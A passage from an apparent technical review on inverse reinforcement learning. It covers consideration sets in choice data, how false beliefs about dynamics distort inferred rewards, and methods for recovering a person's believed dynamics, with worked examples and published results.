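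Assuming full attention made the students look less sensitive to price than they were, and Goeree's computer buyers more sensitive. The direction of the error depends on which products people tend to notice, so no standard adjustment would correct both.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then studied 79,286 people with Medicare prescription drug insurance in the United States, who had about 12 plans to choose from. Almost 94 percent kept the previous year's plan. A model that assumes people consider every plan can explain this only if switching is very unpleasant, and under that model the estimated cost of switching was $1,224. When the researchers allowed for inattention, the estimate fell to $287, and they estimated that only 15 percent of people looked beyond their current plan in a given year. Allowing for inattention also changed how people appeared to feel about financial risk, from liking it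 to disliking it.

The difference matters for policy. Their model predicts that automatically moving everyone to a cheaper plan, with the right to opt out, would bring negligible benefits on average, while moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones. But nobody observed which plans these people considered, and some of the estimates look odd. The model implies that people hardly care about a plan's out-of-pocket costs once they notice the plan, and that these costs affect choices almost entirely through attention. In *Choice*, McFadden also fits a two-stage model to health insurance decisions, but lets unobserved factors link attention and choice, and uses information specific to each stage to tell them apart.

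Sales forecasts offer another check when nobody can observe attention. *Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets* (Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano, 2023) found that models with a consideration stage clearly outperformed standard ones on online platforms, where customers look at only a few of the listings. Better forecasts support the idea that people ignore options, but they don't prove that a model has correctly separated attention from taste.

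### Settling for a range

Barseghyan and colleagues assume little about attention beyond each person having considered at least some minimum number of options. If someone considered at least three out of five, they missed at most two, so their choice must be one of their three favourites. This usually leaves a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to 111,890 American households choosing a car insurance deductible, the amount a customer pays before the insurer covers the rest. The options were $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. About 15 percent of households picked $200, which is puzzling because going from $100 to $200 saved exactly as much on the premium as going from $200 to $250. If that saving is worth an extra $100 of risk, it should also be worth an extra $50. A household that considered all five options should therefore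 almost always have preferred either $100 or $250 to $200, yet fewer households chose those two combined than chose $200. This is easy to explain if some households were choosing from an incomplete set. The researchers estimate that at least 76 percent of households must have chosen from a set missing at least one option, provided their model of how people value risk is right.

The average household would pay between $62 and $307 above the expected loss to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000. Two models gave far narrower ranges because their assumptions about attention specified exactly how choice sets form. Those ranges, $115 to $117 and $211 to $216, do not overlap.

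The range also depends on assumptions. If a household might have considered only one option, we can't learn its preferences from its choice, as with the novice who may have had no alternative. Random error in people's choices also weakens the conclusions. When Barseghyan and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation half the typical price gap between deductibles, the data no longer ruled out that every household was indifferent to risk.

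### From shopping to demonstrations

McFadden's theorem supports estimating the sum over trajectories from a sample, but only if the person could have produced every trajectory in the sample. Jonnavittula and Losey's method, which compares each demonstration with simpler variants, violates the theorem's positive conditioning requirement because it can turn an elaborate motion into a simple one but not the reverse. Suppose a user is indifferent between the two and shows each half the time. When the user shows the elaborate motion, the learner treats the simple one as a rejected alternative, but it never does the opposite, so it wrongly assigns the elaborate motion a higher reward. The error may be small when people put in extra effort only to get what they want, as the students carrying coffee did. Random deformations are less prone to this error, since a small wobble is about as likely to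 turn one motion into another as to turn it back.

Other methods work poorly when there are many possible trajectories. With 1,000 trajectories, Manski's formula sums over about $10^{301}$ sets. Assuming that each trajectory is considered independently is a poor shortcut because an unsteady hand removes all the good trajectories together. A designer could instead describe the possible sets with one or two numbers, such as how steadily the person can hold the cup, and average over those. Barseghyan and colleagues' approach would reveal very little here. If the learner knows only that the person considered at least ten of the 1,000 trajectories, the demonstration could be anything from their favourite to their 991st choice.

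Robots also have much less data. The Yale students made 50 choices each, while the students in Jonnavittula and Losey's study gave three to five demonstrations per task. Pooling demonstrations from people who use the same joystick would help only if they were equally skilled. Otherwise the pooled set would include motions that novices can't perform. The robot could build a better sufficient set by letting each user try out the controls before the task and recording what they manage to do.

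Goeree's use of advertising also suggests an experiment. A robot's designer can change what a person can do without changing what they want, for example by giving the novice a steadier joystick. If the novice then spills less, the learner has evidence that the earlier spills came from the controls, as long as the new joystick doesn't also change how the novice wants the cup carried.

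## How far does a false belief about dynamics distort the inferred reward?

A learner can infer the wrong reward from someone who misjudges where their actions will lead, even if the learner knows exactly which options that person considered. A steadier joystick changes what the person can do, but it doesn't correct this misjudgment.

Suppose a traveller can stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue along a dangerous path to a goal worth 1.2. The traveller reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise gets nothing, so continuing is worth 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 on average and stopping is the better choice. But the traveller believes the probability is 0.95, expects 1.14, and sets off for the goal.

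A learner that assumes the traveller knows the true odds will infer that the goal is worth more than 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, because the traveller gave up a sure 1 for a 0.7 chance of reaching it. This rules out the true value. Suppose a robot then uses this bound in a new place, where it can reach the goal with probability 0.75. It expects at least 0.75 × 1.43 = 1.07 from trying for the goal, so it does, but trying is really worth 0.9 on average. The robot loses 0.1 by passing up the waypoint, even though it knows the exact odds in the new place.

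### The size of the error in the simplest case

If the traveller is a noisy chooser and the learner watches many trips, it can estimate the goal's value instead of just a lower limit. Let $g$ be the true value, $p$ the real chance of reaching the goal and $b$ the chance the traveller believes. The learner picks the estimate $\hat g$ that makes its model match how often the traveller goes for the goal:

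$$\beta(p\,\hat g - 1) = \beta(b\,g - 1) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat g = \frac{b}{p}\,g$$

| Chance the traveller believes (real chance 0.7) | Inferred value of the goal (truth 1.2) | Chance of success above which a robot would choose the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.86 | Never |
| 0.65 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.71 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 1.63 | 0.61 |

A slightly wrong belief does little harm here. But if the traveller is too pessimistic, the learner can infer the opposite preference. When the traveller believes the chance is 0.5, the learner ranks the goal below the waypoint, and a robot using that estimate would take the waypoint even if it could reach the goal for certain.

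The ratio $b/p$ also changes from place to place. If the same traveller believes 0.95 where the real chance is 0.9, the learner infers 1.27 there instead of 1.63, so no single wrong reward explains the traveller's behaviour everywhere. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers guarantees for mistaken experts only if one reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour under all the dynamics the learner might test. A false belief about dynamics generally won't meet that condition, though a wrong $\beta$ can.

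### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of the person always gives a nearly correct reward. They compare the person's real *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state, with the policy the learner's model predicts. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the real to the predicted probability for the actions the person takes. It is zero when the policies agree. The reward error is the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

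Their first theorem states that when actions are continuous, for any recorded dataset and any learner's model, there is a person whose policy is as close to the model as you like, whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, and whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The theorem puts the squared error above half the largest possible squared distance between rewards. A quarter is the safe figure, because an estimate in the middle of a range is off by at most half the range, which makes its squared error at most a quarter of the range squared.

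In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. The person wants low numbers but greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The learner sees one action, at 1, and infers that the person wants high numbers. Because the interval can be arbitrarily narrow, the two policies are almost the same.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the quirk must occur at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. The example is even more contrived because the person would almost never act within the narrow interval around the recorded action, even though that action has the highest probability density.

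Their second theorem gives a bound:

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\bigr]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, $\pi^*$ is the person's policy, and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the learner's model predicts under the true reward. The average runs over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ comes from assuming *strong log-concavity*, which means that the log-probability of an action, plotted against the reward parameters, bends downwards by at least $c$ everywhere and so has one clear peak.

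A shorter argument than the published one shows where the bound comes from, and it needs the assumption only for the learner's model. With unlimited data, $\hat\theta$ fits the person's behaviour at least as well as $\theta^*$ does, and the curvature makes the improvement in average log-likelihood at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2$. The learner's model can't fit better than the policy that produced the data, so the improvement is at most the KL divergence.

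In the traveller's case, let $\beta = 1$ and let the goal's value lie between 1 and 4. The KL divergence is 0.011 and $c$ is 0.060, so the estimate can be off by at most 0.61. It is off by 0.43. The theorem is less informative about people whose choices are more consistent. With $\beta = 10$, the error is still 0.43, but the bound on its square is over two million. A traveller this consistent would go for a very valuable goal almost every time, so the log-probability curve is nearly flat at the high end and $c$ is close to zero.

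Strong log-concavity can also fail. It requires that once increasing a reward makes an action less attractive, increasing it further never makes the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example of a nine-square grid where going up is best if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

### From beliefs to policies

A corollary connects the bound to beliefs about dynamics. Let $\Delta_P$ be the largest error in the person's beliefs about any action, added up over all the states that action could lead to. Then the KL divergence is at most

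$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ the discount factor. As the belief error shrinks to zero, so does the divergence, and under log-concavity the reward error shrinks with it.

In the gridworlds that Hong and colleagues used, however, the multiplier is 100,000, because there are five actions, rewards go up to 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.98. If the person misjudges the chance of slipping by one percentage point, $\Delta_P$ is 0.02 and the bound is 2,000, but no two of the policies in question could differ by more than about 280 in those grids. The corollary therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which has to come from the experiments.

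The gridworlds resemble the traveller's problem. Each has 8 by 4 squares, with lava, a waypoint that earns 1 for each remaining step, and a goal that earns 3. Moves go in the wrong direction 30 percent of the time. The simulated person underestimates how often this happens and heads for the goal even when the waypoint is much closer and safer. The learner has to infer only the goal's reward, from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4.

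In all three grids, the reward error rose with the policy divergence, less than proportionally and without sudden jumps. The same belief error caused a larger reward error in one grid than in the others, but it also changed the person's policy more in that grid. The policy divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a falling craft onto a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position. The simulated pilots misjudged how much a burst of power would accelerate the craft, used too little, and came down short of the pad.

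They also recorded flights by 10 people and trained a program to imitate them. The people tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed they were skilled pilots would tend to infer that the landing pad was closer to the middle than it was. The researchers then changed the learner's model of the pilot in stages, from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved.

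The error had to be small by the last stage because the learner's model was then the same policy that produced the data. Its steady fall over the earlier stages is more informative. The flights also reflect all of the pilots' shortcomings, so they don't isolate the effect of false beliefs. In all of these tests, the learner had to infer only a single number, which matters a great deal.

### When the smallest error is enough

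Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about the same kind of error. They call a learner's model robust if every reward function the learner could infer with it has the same best policies as the true one. The Boltzmann-rational model is robust to many errors about how people choose, as long as they take the best action most often and every other action sometimes. But no standard model is robust if the learner has the dynamics wrong at all.

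That test is strict, since a reward that is almost right still fails it. Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct dynamics would give nearly correct behaviour, but left the question open. They answered it a year later in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which replaced the pass-or-fail test with a distance called STARC. To compute it, you remove any differences between two reward functions that never affect which policy is better, scale both to the same size, and take half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

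They proved that if the person's believed dynamics differ from the learner's by any amount, the learner can't guarantee that its inferred reward is less than 0.5 away from the true one. A reward function that scores every policy the same is exactly 0.5 away from every reward function that doesn't. So the learner's guarantee is no better than if it ignored the person and returned a constant reward.

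The mechanism needs only one action with two possible outcomes. Suppose the person believes the odds are 51 to 49, while the learner correctly assumes they are 50 to 50.

| Reward for the first outcome | Reward for the second outcome | Value the person expects | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | −50 | 1 | 0 |
| 540 | −560 | 1 | −10 |
| −440 | 460 | 1 | 10 |

In the second row, the person expects 0.51 × 50 − 0.49 × 50 = 1, but the true odds are even, so the expected reward is 0. People with any of these four reward functions would value the action at 1 and behave identically, so more demonstrations of this choice can't distinguish the four functions. In every case, the learner infers a value of 1 for the action. If the third row is true, a robot that takes the action instead of a sure zero loses 10 on average because the person's believed odds were off by one percentage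 point.

Skalse and Abate make the argument for any two different sets of odds. You can always find rewards for the two outcomes that average to one chosen value under the first set and to any other value under the second. They show that the theorem holds even if the odds differ for only one action in one state.

They also describe a grid example in which the error is larger. The person believes the floor is slippery, so a step to the right might end up straight right, up and right, or down and right, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives 2 for the two diagonal moves and −1 for the straight one, with the signs flipped for movement to the left. Both average 1 for a step right on a slippery floor, so a person with either one will go right. If the floor isn't slippery, a person with the second reward function should have gone left.

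A pairwise query would distinguish these cases. If the learner showed two finished runs, one ending in each outcome, the person in the first row of the table would be indifferent, and the person in the third row would almost always pick the first outcome.

### Why the two results are compatible

Both sets of results come down to how badly a person misvalues an action. With two outcomes, believed odds $b$ and real odds $q$ for the first, the error is

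$$(b - q)\,(R_1 - R_2)$$

The belief error multiplied by the gap between outcomes is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 for the traveller and 0.01 × 1,100 = 11 in the third row of the table. Hong and colleagues limit the rewards, which also limits this gap. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, so the gap can be large enough to make the product large even when the belief error is tiny.

Few people care that intensely about which of two outcomes occurs while being almost indifferent to the gamble as a whole. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition is a worst-case one, so a single awkward pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. They suggest softening it by having the designer specify a set of plausible rewards from which the learner must always pick. If the set contains the true reward with 99 percent probability, any guarantee for the set holds with the same probability. The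 difficulty is finding a set that leaves out the awkward pairs but keeps the true reward.

Limiting the size of rewards isn't enough by itself. Dividing everything in the third row by 560 leaves no reward larger than 1, but the person still prefers an action that is really worse than nothing. Hong and colleagues' bound also depends on the curvature of the likelihood. When the learner has to infer both rewards, it can raise one and lower the other by the same amount, however large, without changing the average under even odds. The likelihood is flat in that direction, so $c$ is zero and the bound no longer applies. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that only one reward function fits the data best.

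Suppose instead that the learner already knows the second outcome is worth −50 and has to infer only the first, whose true reward is 50. It solves $0.5x - 25 = 1$ and gets 52. With one unknown, an error of one percentage point in the probability produces a 4 percent error in the reward. Hong and colleagues saw this kind of result in their experiments.

Even this small error can look large under a different measure. Suppose the robot can choose between the action and a sure reward of 0.5. It takes the action because it expects a reward of 1, but the action is really worth zero. The inferred reward ranks the two options in the wrong order, so in a world with only this decision the STARC distance would be 1, the maximum. The loss of 0.5 is the full difference between the robot's best and worst options here, but it is trivial next to rewards of 50, so whether the error matters depends on the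 other rewards in the robot's task.

One of Skalse and Abate's main objections to the earlier paper is its choice of distance. Multiplying a reward function by 10 moves it a long way in straight-line distance without changing any preferences, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same outcome are very close together but represent opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate also object that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice and that it is hard to tell when strong log-concavity holds. They repeated all three criticisms in their longer treatment of the subject.

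Hong and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this. They list a better measure of reward similarity as future work, and they warn that someone who relies on the bound where log-concavity fails could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it. They also explain that they didn't bound the robot's performance directly because a new environment can amplify any small disagreement between two rewards, so such a bound requires some knowledge of where the robot will work.

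They wrote before the 2024 theorem and don't discuss it. They object that their own negative result needs a person constructed to fool the learner. The same objection applies, less strongly, to someone with rewards of 540 and −560, because the construction in their result has to be fitted to the recorded actions, whereas the flat direction exists whatever the data.

Skalse and Abate's negative theorems concern what a learner can guarantee, and do not establish how often a wrong model of behaviour produces an incorrect reward. Later researchers have sometimes overstated these results. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, describes them as showing that a wrong model almost always produces an incorrect reward. Skalse and Abate also found that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a wide range of mistakes about how people choose, as long as the dynamics are right.

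### What it costs to assume correct beliefs

Neither theory predicts how much common false beliefs will distort the inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tried to measure this distortion by simulating people with known biases, since nobody can look up a real person's true reward to check the inferred one. Two of the biases are false beliefs about dynamics.

One bias is the *illusion of control*, the tendency to overestimate one's power over chance events. The simulated person raises each probability to a power $n$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $n = 3.5$, a 0.7 chance becomes 0.95, so the traveller could be an example of this bias. The other is *optimism*, in which the person multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that grows with the outcome's value. An optimist's beliefs depend on what they want, so a learner can't work out the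 beliefs before the reward.

The experiments used exact Bayesian inference in 20 randomly generated worlds, each with 10 states, two actions per state and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner's score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. When the learner treated a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than a learner that skipped the inference and kept its prior.

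In the traveller's case, the learner starts with two candidate values for the goal, 1.2 and 1.63, and gives each a probability of 1 in 2. $\beta$ is 10, the value Chan and colleagues used for their Boltzmann-rational model. A traveller who believes the probability is 0.95 goes for the goal on about eight of ten trips. If the learner assumes the traveller knows the real odds, it then lowers the probability of the true value to about 1 in 15,000.

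This fits with Hong and colleagues' findings, because their bound allows a large reward error when the person's policy is far from the model. Hong and colleagues studied what happens as a bias shrinks, while Chan and colleagues included strong biases. However, Chan and colleagues' simulated worlds were small, and their driving simulator tested short-sightedness, not false beliefs about dynamics.

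A learner can infer more from a biased person's choices than from a well-informed person's, provided it models the bias correctly. A traveller who knows the real chance of reaching the goal should stop at the waypoint whenever the goal is worth less than 1.43, so stopping doesn't show whether the goal is worth 1.1 or 0.5. A traveller who believes the chance is 0.95 goes for any goal worth more than 1.05, so a learner that accounts for this belief can tell those two values apart.

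In the random worlds, with 30-step demonstrations, optimism was the most informative bias. The illusion of control with $n = 0.1$ was second. A power below 1 actually describes the opposite illusion, because it pushes all probabilities towards equality, so the person underestimates how much their actions matter.

The learner doesn't need to know exactly how strong the bias is. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that used the Boltzmann-rational model. If the learner assumes the traveller believes 0.9 when they actually believe 0.95, it estimates the goal's value at 1.27. That is much closer to the truth than 1.63, so even a rough estimate of the person's belief would be useful, if their behaviour can provide one.

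## Can a person's believed dynamics be recovered from behaviour?

A learner that sees only the traveller's trips can't work out both how much the traveller values the goal and how likely they think they are to reach it, because their choice depends on the product of the two. With $\beta = 10$, a traveller who sets off for the goal on about eight trips in ten must put that product at about 1.14, and many combinations of value and believed chance give the same product.

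| Chance the traveller believes | Value of the goal | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.70 | 1.63 | 1.14 |
| 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

These four travellers behave identically, so observing more trips improves the estimate of the product but never separates its two factors. The third row is the true one, but a learner that assumes the traveller's beliefs are correct picks the second, because the real chance is 0.7.

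Rawat and Rust count the unknowns and show that the problem gets worse in larger worlds. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a complete record of behaviour supplies $|S|(|A|-1)$ numbers, while beliefs about dynamics involve $|S|^2|A|$ probabilities. On a grid of 49 squares with four possible moves, the learner has to infer 9,604 believed probabilities, as well as the reward, from 147 numbers.

If the learner already knows the reward, it can solve for the belief. Suppose the goal is a prize that the learner knows the traveller values at 1.2. Dividing 1.14 by 1.2 gives the believed chance of 0.95. The standard error of this figure would be about 0.07 after ten trips and about 0.02 after a hundred. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025) that works this way. The researchers could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected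 their chances because they could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. They also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take.

### What the impossibility result says

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes every bias and false belief. By their first theorem, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof needs only a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

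So even knowing what the person would do in every state doesn't rule out any reward function. Acting cautiously doesn't protect a robot either, because whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

When too many explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

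- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each step, and does it.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks what they want least.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and these three add only a few lines to that. A realistic explanation is longer because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. A realistic explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, which negates both the reward and the planner. For example, the traveller who wants to reach the goal and overrates their chances becomes one who dreads the goal and chooses whatever they expect to like least.

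The theorem doesn't rule out inferring what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what counts as sensible behaviour, and that a learner needs some too. Pairwise queries, for example, rely on the assumption that people usually pick the option they prefer. Part of the argument is also informal. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and the length of a program depends on the programming language.

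The theorem allows planners of every kind, but behaviour still doesn't identify the reward if the learner assumes that a person's only failing is a false belief about dynamics. Any reward function that depends on the state reached and isn't the same everywhere can explain what the person does. A perfectly rational person with that reward would act the same way if they believed that, in every state, the action this person takes leads to the best state and every other action leads to the worst. The learner therefore has to restrict the possible beliefs as well.

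### Fitting the beliefs on tasks with known rewards

Recordings show only what really happened, so the learner has to infer the person's beliefs about the dynamics from their actions. Reddy and colleagues narrow down the possible beliefs by watching the person do tasks whose rewards the learner already knows. They then use the fitted beliefs to infer rewards on other tasks.

The person first performs $n$ tasks with known rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$, such as moving to different marked squares. The learner assumes that the person's believed dynamics $T$ are the same in every task and don't change with practice. It also assumes that the person chooses well given those beliefs, in the sense of the *soft Bellman equation*:

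$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\bigl[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\bigr], \qquad V_i(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q_i(s,a)}$$

The left-hand part is the earlier formula for the value of an action. The right-hand part is the value of a state, which is a smoothed maximum of its actions' values. If a state offers two actions worth 5 and 0, its value is 5.007, and if both are worth 5, its value is 5.69. This smoothing makes the equation "soft" and suits a person who will sometimes pick a worse action later on. The equation has no $\beta$ because it is included in the scale of the rewards.

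The Boltzmann formula turns these values into the probability of each action. The learner looks for the $T$ and $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ that make the recorded actions most probable while satisfying the soft Bellman equation in every state. This constraint forces all the values to follow from the known rewards and a single set of believed dynamics. Without it, the learner could choose values that fit the actions perfectly and learn nothing about the person's beliefs.

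In practice, Reddy and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty and minimise

$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2$$

The first sum runs over the recorded actions, and $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The term $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two sides of the equation for $Q_i$, and $\rho$ sets the weight on these differences. When there are too many states to check, the learner checks a random sample.

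Once it has $T$, the learner holds it fixed and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the tasks with unknown rewards, using $T$ in place of the real dynamics.

### Why one known task is not enough

Reddy and colleagues warn that if the only known task is to reach the top right corner of a grid, the learner may infer that the person believes every action leads straight to the best state. That belief would make all four actions equally attractive, so it gives each recorded action a probability of only a quarter. The recorded actions become almost certain if the person instead believes that the action they take leads straight to the corner and the other three don't, but the learner has then learned nothing about the person's real expectations.

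Observing the person on more tasks rules out explanations such as a belief that "up" jumps to one particular corner. On a 49-square grid where any square can be the target, the person has to use each of the four buttons for about 12 targets from a given square. The belief about "up" explains why they press it to reach that corner, but not why they press it to reach the other targets.

The second remedy is a prior that keeps the beliefs close to the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person who presses $a$ expects the result of some real action $a'$, possibly a different one:

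$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a'} T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a')\, f(a' \mid s,a)$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the person means $a'$ when they press $a$. The person can confuse the buttons but can't believe in moves that no button makes. On the grid, this leaves 12 unknown numbers per square instead of 192.

The prior also excludes some ordinary mistakes. No real action takes the traveller to the goal with a probability above 0.7, so no mixture of real actions does either. A learner with this prior can't represent the traveller's belief that the chance is 0.95.

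### Tests with scrambled controls

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who misunderstood what the buttons did in a 7 by 7 grid. One user had the same confusion on every square, so that "left" might always move them down, while another's confusion could vary from square to square. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the fitted beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew, and the uniform confusion was much easier to learn. The prior helped with the uniform confusion and had mixed effects on the varying one.

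In a second simulation, the user steered a moving point with arrow keys. The keys changed the point's acceleration, but the user thought they set its velocity and that the point had no inertia. After 49 tasks, the learner had identified both mistakes.

The researchers tested reward inference on the grid with uniform confusion. They inferred a reward, computed the best behaviour for it, and measured how much true reward that behaviour earned. Standard inference recovered the reward only when it used the fitted beliefs instead of the real dynamics.

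Reddy and colleagues also tried a variant of the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016), which estimates rewards and dynamics together. It did better than chance but much worse than fitting the beliefs first. Part of the difference presumably comes from the tasks with known rewards. The need for these tasks is also the main drawback of Reddy and colleagues' method, since someone has to find tasks where there is no doubt about what the person wants.

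Their algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but they found that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn. An example with two buttons and two lights shows why. A person who presses the left button may want the left light, or may want the right light and think the buttons are swapped. Watching the person pursue other unknown targets doesn't help, because swapping the belief and all the targets together leaves every press unchanged. Watching them pursue a single known target shows which belief they hold, though noise in their presses leaves some uncertainty.

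### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

The human study used Lunar Lander, as Hong and colleagues did. It had nine tasks with known rewards, one for each landing site, and each of the 12 participants flew 45 times without help. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of the seven settings that govern the game's physics and checked which ones made the players' actions look most sensible. Game speed mattered far more than the other settings. The players flew as if the game ran more slowly than it did, with weaker forces, and often hit the ground.

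The researchers then used the fitted model to help the players. Each time a player pressed a key, the program worked out where the player expected the craft to go and took the action whose real effect would be closest to that. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

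| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |

The first two rows are consistent with a false belief. Without help, players mostly felt that the craft did what they pressed but not what they meant, and only the rating for intended actions rose significantly with help. The low rating for improvement without help also somewhat supports the assumption that beliefs stayed the same during those flights.

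The study tested assistance rather than reward recovery, because the learner was given the rewards throughout. Better landings also don't prove that the fitted model matches what the players believed. The help slowed the craft by 30 percent on average, which would make the game easier for most people. Players with slow reactions would also fly as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The algorithm attributes every systematic error to beliefs because its model includes no other cause.

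Reddy and colleagues mention that people might instead know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) builds this possibility into the inference under the name *inverse construal*. For example, a traveller might know that the path fails three times in ten but ignore this when planning, so telling them the odds would not change the plan. The simplification might also differ between tasks, and then dynamics fitted on known tasks would mislead the learner on new ones.

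### Estimating the reward and the beliefs together

Tasks with known rewards aren't always available, so several groups have tried to infer a person's rewards and believed dynamics from the same behaviour. They all need some other assumption to separate the two.

Herman and colleagues set out the general problem, in which the reward, the expert's believed dynamics and the real dynamics are all unknown. Their main insight is that an expert's choices contain information about places the expert never visits. For example, someone who takes a long route around a forest probably expects it to be hard to cross.

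They tested this on a grid made from a satellite image, where a move succeeded 80 percent of the time in the open and 30 percent in forest. Their method predicted the expert's behaviour better than two earlier methods, especially with few demonstrations, and it kept an advantage on a second map. But they set the expert's beliefs equal to the real dynamics. That assumption makes the problem solvable, but it also means the tests included no mistaken beliefs. For the traveller, the recorded trips would fix the believed chance at 0.7, and the method would value the goal at 1.63.

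Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the expert's beliefs are probably accurate. Their learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\bigl[\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \log T(s' \mid s,a)\bigr]$$

where the average runs over the recorded steps. The first term rewards a good account of the expert's actions. The second rewards believed dynamics that match what really happened, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters.

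A test on a 5 by 5 grid shows the effect of setting $\lambda$ too small. The expert walked to the top right corner, and the learner had to estimate how likely each square was to be the target. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the learner gave that corner a probability of only 0.21. It also inferred that the expert believed in diagonal moves towards the goal, which the grid doesn't allow. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability rose to 0.43 and the learner inferred fewer impossible moves. Wei and colleagues explain that a learner without such a prior can't tell whether the goal is very desirable or the expert is too optimistic about reaching it.

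If a person really is too optimistic, this prior favours the wrong belief. Every row of the traveller's table explains the choices equally well, so the result depends only on the prior. Any positive $\lambda$ selects the real chance of 0.7, and the estimate for the goal is again 1.63. In larger problems the choices can constrain the beliefs in other ways, so the size of $\lambda$ would matter.

Wei and colleagues mainly wanted robust behaviour from limited recordings. With a large $\lambda$, the estimated dynamics stay accurate where the learner has data and become pessimistic elsewhere, so the learner avoids unfamiliar situations. On simulated running and walking robots, their two algorithms beat earlier methods in six of nine settings. The experts in those tests weren't mistaken about the dynamics either, and Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

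Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tested people with mistaken beliefs about a robot's dynamics, using ratings instead of demonstrations. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood, so it skips the living room. An owner who doesn't know it gets stuck gives it a low rating, even though skipping the room is the right choice.

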